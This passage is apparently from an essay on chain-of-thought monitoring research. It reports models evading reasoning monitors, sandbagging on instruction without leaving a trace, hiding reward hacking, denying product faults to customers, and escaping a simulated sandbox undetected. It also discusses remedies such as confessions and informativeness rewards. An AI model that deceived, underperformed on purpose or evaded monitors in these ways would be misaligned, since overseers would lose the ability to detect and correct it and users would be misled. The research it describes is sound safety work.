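To score the monitor, the team had to know what each model had actually done. Some tests changed the prompt, for example by warning the model that OpenAI wouldn't deploy it if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. If the model then got more questions wrong, its reasoning ought to mention the warning. Other tests used tasks with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires one of a few theorems, and the monitor had to find evidence that the model had used one of them. In a third group, the result itself showed what the model had done. If a coding task was impossible and the model's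 program still passed the task's tests, the model must have tampered with something.

The monitor's score was

TPR × TNR,

where TPR is the share of real cases that it flags and TNR is the share of other cases that it correctly lets through. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The score stays the same however common the misbehaviour is, which allows a fair comparison between models that misbehave at different rates. But a company also has to care about how common it is. A monitor that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.98. If only 10 of a face's 10,000 answers are lies, that monitor will catch about 10 of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

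Monitors given only actions and answers got middling scores. Those given only the chain of thought did much better at every level of reasoning effort, and those given everything generally did best. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that letting the monitor reason for longer raised its scores faster when it had access to the chain of thought.

So a company that checked only its face's messages to people would be using the weakest of these monitors. The results may overstate how well monitors that saw only the reasoning would work with a separate face, though, because one model wrote both the reasoning and the answer. A face makes some choices of its own, which may leave no trace in the mind's text. The monitor that read everything is the closest equivalent to checking a face against its mind.

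OpenAI generally found its models very monitorable, but the scores were very low on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can spot sycophancy in the reasoning. This matters because approval training is most likely to teach a face sycophancy. In a split system, the monitor could at least compare the face's verdict with the mind's, but that won't help if the mind is also biased towards the user and its reasoning doesn't show why.

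Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of their test data in April 2026 (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so anyone with a mind model and a face model could run these tests on the pair. Nobody seems to have published the results of doing so.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described it as possibly safer than earlier models but harder to monitor. OpenAI's system card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. On the company's standard tests, Astra's chain of thought contained less information that would reveal its misbehaviour than those of earlier models, partly because Astra writes less before it answers. The drop was uneven, and on some tests monitors did about as well as they had with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

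The card also reports a sharp rise in what OpenAI calls controllability, or how often a model can obey an instruction about what its reasoning may contain. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't keep a topic out of its reasoning on request probably can't keep a plan out either. In March, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, which scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

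Comparing chains of similar length is fair, since short ones should be easier to control. But it understates the change, because Astra tends to write shorter chains. Astra also wasn't the first model with this ability. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

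In OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitors that read only its reasoning, in some cases when it merely knew that a monitor was there. Monitors that read both its reasoning and its actions performed much better. Tomek Korbak said that these monitors, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, still worked reliably. That slightly overstates their reliability, because the card also reports a "non-negligible" rate of evasion against the company's internal monitors in some sabotage tests. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide a long calculation inside innocent text. When Astra had to solve a mathematics problem alongside its main task, a monitor that saw everything always detected it.

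This is fairly good evidence in favor of the split. If the face announces a successful booking after the mind has recorded an error, a monitor can compare that claim with both a text and an action. The comparison helps much less when nothing incriminating appears in either. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in some tests and hide it, and found that it could. If the model tried this on its own initiative, the company concluded, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

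OpenAI finds it somewhat reassuring that evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. That category includes more than it seems to, because a model can write down the innocent parts of a plan and leave out only its purpose. For example, a mind could write out its calculations of the restaurant's rent, wages and takings but leave out its decision to please the investor, which requires no arithmetic.

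Action monitors may be becoming less effective too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published new tests in December. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes one in which AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the least protected version, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version of the model without safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. The monitor also caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes. Still, a developer who loses access to a model's reasoning can't count on monitoring its actions to make up for the loss.

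### Why the reasoning became less revealing

The cause matters because the split can remove only some of the possible causes. If training for attractive answers spilled over into Astra's reasoning, separate weights and reward targeting should help. If more intelligent models have less need to write things down, a mind will become less informative whether or not it has a face.

OpenAI favours the explanation from intelligence. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported on two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it controls what it writes. Models can do more without written reasoning as their base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so a model that always gives the right piece a one-in-ten chance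 has a perplexity of 10. Much of the first stage of training is aimed at lowering it. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the same link and wants every leading company to publish its figures.

According to 凤凰网, AISI found that Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got past 6 minutes. Astra's system card had warned that an earlier version of this estimate might be too high, because the problems could have been in the model's training data. But even 20 minutes would be a big jump, larger than the usual pace of improvement would suggest.

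That has led people to look for another cause, and one candidate is the network's design. Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it runs the same layers more than once before it writes the next piece of text. This lets it think more without writing. OpenAI says that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth and that the effect on monitoring so far is minimal. But its November study found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, so a design that used more of them could harm monitoring more.

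Training pressure is the hardest cause to rule out. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small experimental run that put direct pressure on the reasoning. Over the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in its reasoning became 61% less common. The share of cheats that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its cheats about as often at the end as at the start.

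OpenAI says that it put no direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought. If so, Google's result doesn't explain Astra, but the spillover experiments needed only a penalty on the output. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that length limits give a model a reason to write less, and less writing is a large part of what changed. In March, the company had reported that more reinforcement learning reduced control, but in November it reported that reinforcement learning and text written by other models can both increase it.

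A model might even learn to hide its reasoning from documents it is trained on. Haskins and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on invented documents that taught it to conceal faults in products. The documents then described a monitor that reads chains of thought, and developers who would shut the model down if they found it reasoning about concealment. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and nobody rewarded the model for disguising any. The model kept denying faults to customers, and its reasoning became less revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this result. The internet now has a lot of text about companies reading chains of thought, so something similar could have happened to Astra by accident, though no one has shown that it did.

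Greater intelligence is the best-supported explanation and probably accounts for a good part of the decline. Neither OpenAI's public statements nor its November summary rules out indirect pressure as a contributor, which is the part a split could remove. A company could test whether it contributed by training a mind of Astra's size with reward targeting and measuring how often it controls its reasoning.

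The decline also isn't confined to OpenAI. In May 2026, Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, said, as a personal view, that AI systems which deliberately misbehave can usually be caught because someone reads their reasoning or they admit it. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties behind successful monitoring had weakened, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

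### Poor work that agrees with its explanation

Deliberately poor work is harder to expose than a lie because it can look like an honest mistake. Guan and colleagues ran a cybersecurity test in which a warning gave models a reason to fail. In one example, the model decided in its reasoning to "choose C to be wrong". In another, it got the question wrong, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had failed on purpose.

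They add that some failures like the second one must have been deliberate, since the monitor didn't catch every case in the test. OpenAI found that Astra can fail on purpose without leaving a trace, at least when someone tells it to.

A separate face would not fix this. Suppose the mind drops a working solution and falsely writes that a software library doesn't support it. The face accurately relays that explanation to the researcher, and a monitor that compares the two texts finds that they agree. The fault lies in how the mind did its job, so even a perfectly honest face would pass on the false excuse.

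Keeping approval away from the mind might not prevent this either, since the warning in the cybersecurity test gave the model a reason to fail that had nothing to do with what users like. Researchers have to look outside the texts to detect it, either by checking whether the obstacle exists or by giving the model the same work without the reason to fail. Guan and colleagues did the latter. This kind of comparison can reveal an average drop in performance, but it can't show whether a particular failure was genuine.

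### Confessions

Another approach is to ask the model what it did. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, states whether its answer followed them, and reports any shortcuts or doubts. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a little more for admitting it.

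The approach depends on the truth being easier to write than an invented story that the judge will believe. Otherwise, training will reward the story. Joglekar and colleagues found some support for their assumption, especially where the misbehaviour was blatant. They tested the model for invented facts, ignored instructions, scheming and reward hacking in situations unlike its training. When it had lied or left something out of its answer, it often admitted it, and training modestly improved its honesty.

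OpenAI also reported that, in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of attempts. This is a share of all attempts, including those where the model had nothing to confess. If it misbehaved in a fifth of its attempts, for example, it would have hidden 22% of its misbehaviour, which would still be a useful result but a less impressive one than 4.4% suggests.

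The training seems to be necessary. In its December study, OpenAI asked ordinary reasoning models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". The questions helped monitors, particularly when the models had done little reasoning the first time. They helped less when the monitor saw the reply without the new chain of thought that led to it, so the models evidently revealed less in their replies than in their reasoning. Asking may help even less with newer models, since Astra didn't become easier to monitor when OpenAI prompted it to.

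A confession could tie a face to its mind fairly well. The developer would reward the face's answer for approval and its confession for honesty, and the judge could check the confession against the mind's pages. If the mind wrote that the restaurant will close, a face that claims to have left out nothing important has plainly lied. An ordinary judge often has no such record, so in that respect confessions suit a split system better than the single model they were designed for.

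The flattering answer still reaches the user, and the confession only helps if somebody acts on it. A company might show users the confession beside the answer, but their ratings could then start to depend on how reassuring the confession is, and their approval would shape it as well. A face may also believe its own excuses, as the therapy chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained seemed to, and it would then sincerely report that it had nothing to confess.

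Confessions from the mind are harder to check. The judge would have to know why the mind put the encouraging figures first, or whether it dropped a solution because the solution was bad, and the only record of those reasons is the one the mind wrote.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar and colleagues' remedy trains the reasoning itself by rewarding a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. In their earlier paper, they used a similar reward alongside task and monitor rewards to prevent obfuscation from developing. The new version can repair existing damage, and it is a separate stage of training that needs neither a task reward nor a monitor. This avoids training the model against a monitor, as Bakker and Anwar (2026) explain in a post also called *Monitorability Is Trainable*.

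For each prompt x, the model makes several attempts, each with a chain of thought z and an output o. Let π(o | x, z) be the probability that the model gives to that output after that chain, and let m be the average probability it gives to the same output after all of the chains for that prompt. The reward is

r = (1/|o|) · [log π(o | x, z) − log m],

where |o| is the length of the output.

Suppose a model generates four chains of thought about the friend's restaurant. Two predict that it will close, and two predict that it will survive. The probability of the answer "don't invest" is 0.8 after the pessimistic chains and 0.1 after the optimistic ones, so the average is 0.45. A pessimistic chain followed by "don't invest" then gets a reward of log(0.8/0.45), or about 0.58 before dividing by length. If the probability of "sounds exciting" is 0.9 after every chain, the reward for that answer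 is log(0.9/0.9), which is zero.

The training has two safeguards. The first is to concentrate on the least informative three-quarters of the chains, so that the model can't raise its average by improving the ones that are already clear. The second is a term that penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code between its reasoning and its answers. The penalty discourages such a code but can't guarantee that none will develop.

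Anwar and colleagues tried this on a seven-billion-weight model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide the cheating from a monitor, and on the customer-support model from Haskins and colleagues' experiment.

| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding | Attempts that solved the task properly | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Coding | Cheats that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
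| Customer support | Replies that denied a real fault | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support | Replies that disclosed the fault | 17.3% | 74.6% |
| Customer support | Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Combining the rows shows that uncaught cheats fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, and uncaught denials fell from about 34% of replies to under 2%. False alarms on the coding task rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The repair wasn't complete, because the customer-support model had denied a fault less than 1% of the time before anyone tampered with it.

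Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains. A coding model rewarded for writing more reached the same average length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheats. In the customer-support test, the reasoning stayed about as long as before. This is encouraging for cases like Astra's, because denying a fault takes hardly any reasoning, and the model could easily have left that reasoning unwritten.

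In the third test, Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to keep its reasoning short, which lowered its monitorability on a set of hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

The method also improved models that had not been deliberately damaged. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor's accuracy at predicting whether a small reasoning model would respond safely rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, with both outcomes weighted equally. After the researchers adjusted for length, the method did not seem to give gpt-oss-120b more control over its reasoning on the science questions. Greater control was a risk because any reward for the reasoning breaks the rule that developers should leave it ungraded.

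They haven't established whether the gains would last through further training or hold up in a model that tried to evade monitoring. The method also doesn't help a reader who can't follow the text, or a monitor that draws the wrong conclusion from clear text.

The method could do harm in a system split into a mind and a face if the reward went to the wrong model. Anwar and colleagues use it to update only the chain of thought, which in a split system would mean rewarding the mind for pages that make the face's answer easy to predict. The mind could earn that reward by telling the face what to say. Its pages would then match the flattering answer, so the steering would at least be visible, but the developer would lose the independent forecast that was supposed to expose it.

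It makes more sense to give the reward to the face. A face that calls every restaurant exciting would earn nothing, because its answer doesn't depend on what the mind wrote. But the reward, like Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index, doesn't distinguish an honest face from one that tends to reverse the forecast. A face that says "invest" with a probability of 0.8 after a gloomy forecast and 0.1 after a hopeful one earns the same 0.58 as an honest face, because its answer is just as easy to predict. The developer would still need a judge to tell the two apart.

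The reward also works only if the mind's conclusions vary. If all four sets of pages predict closure, an honest face and a flattering one will each give much the same answer every time, and both will receive almost no reward. A developer could address this by inserting a set of pages with the forecast reversed and checking whether the face's advice changes.
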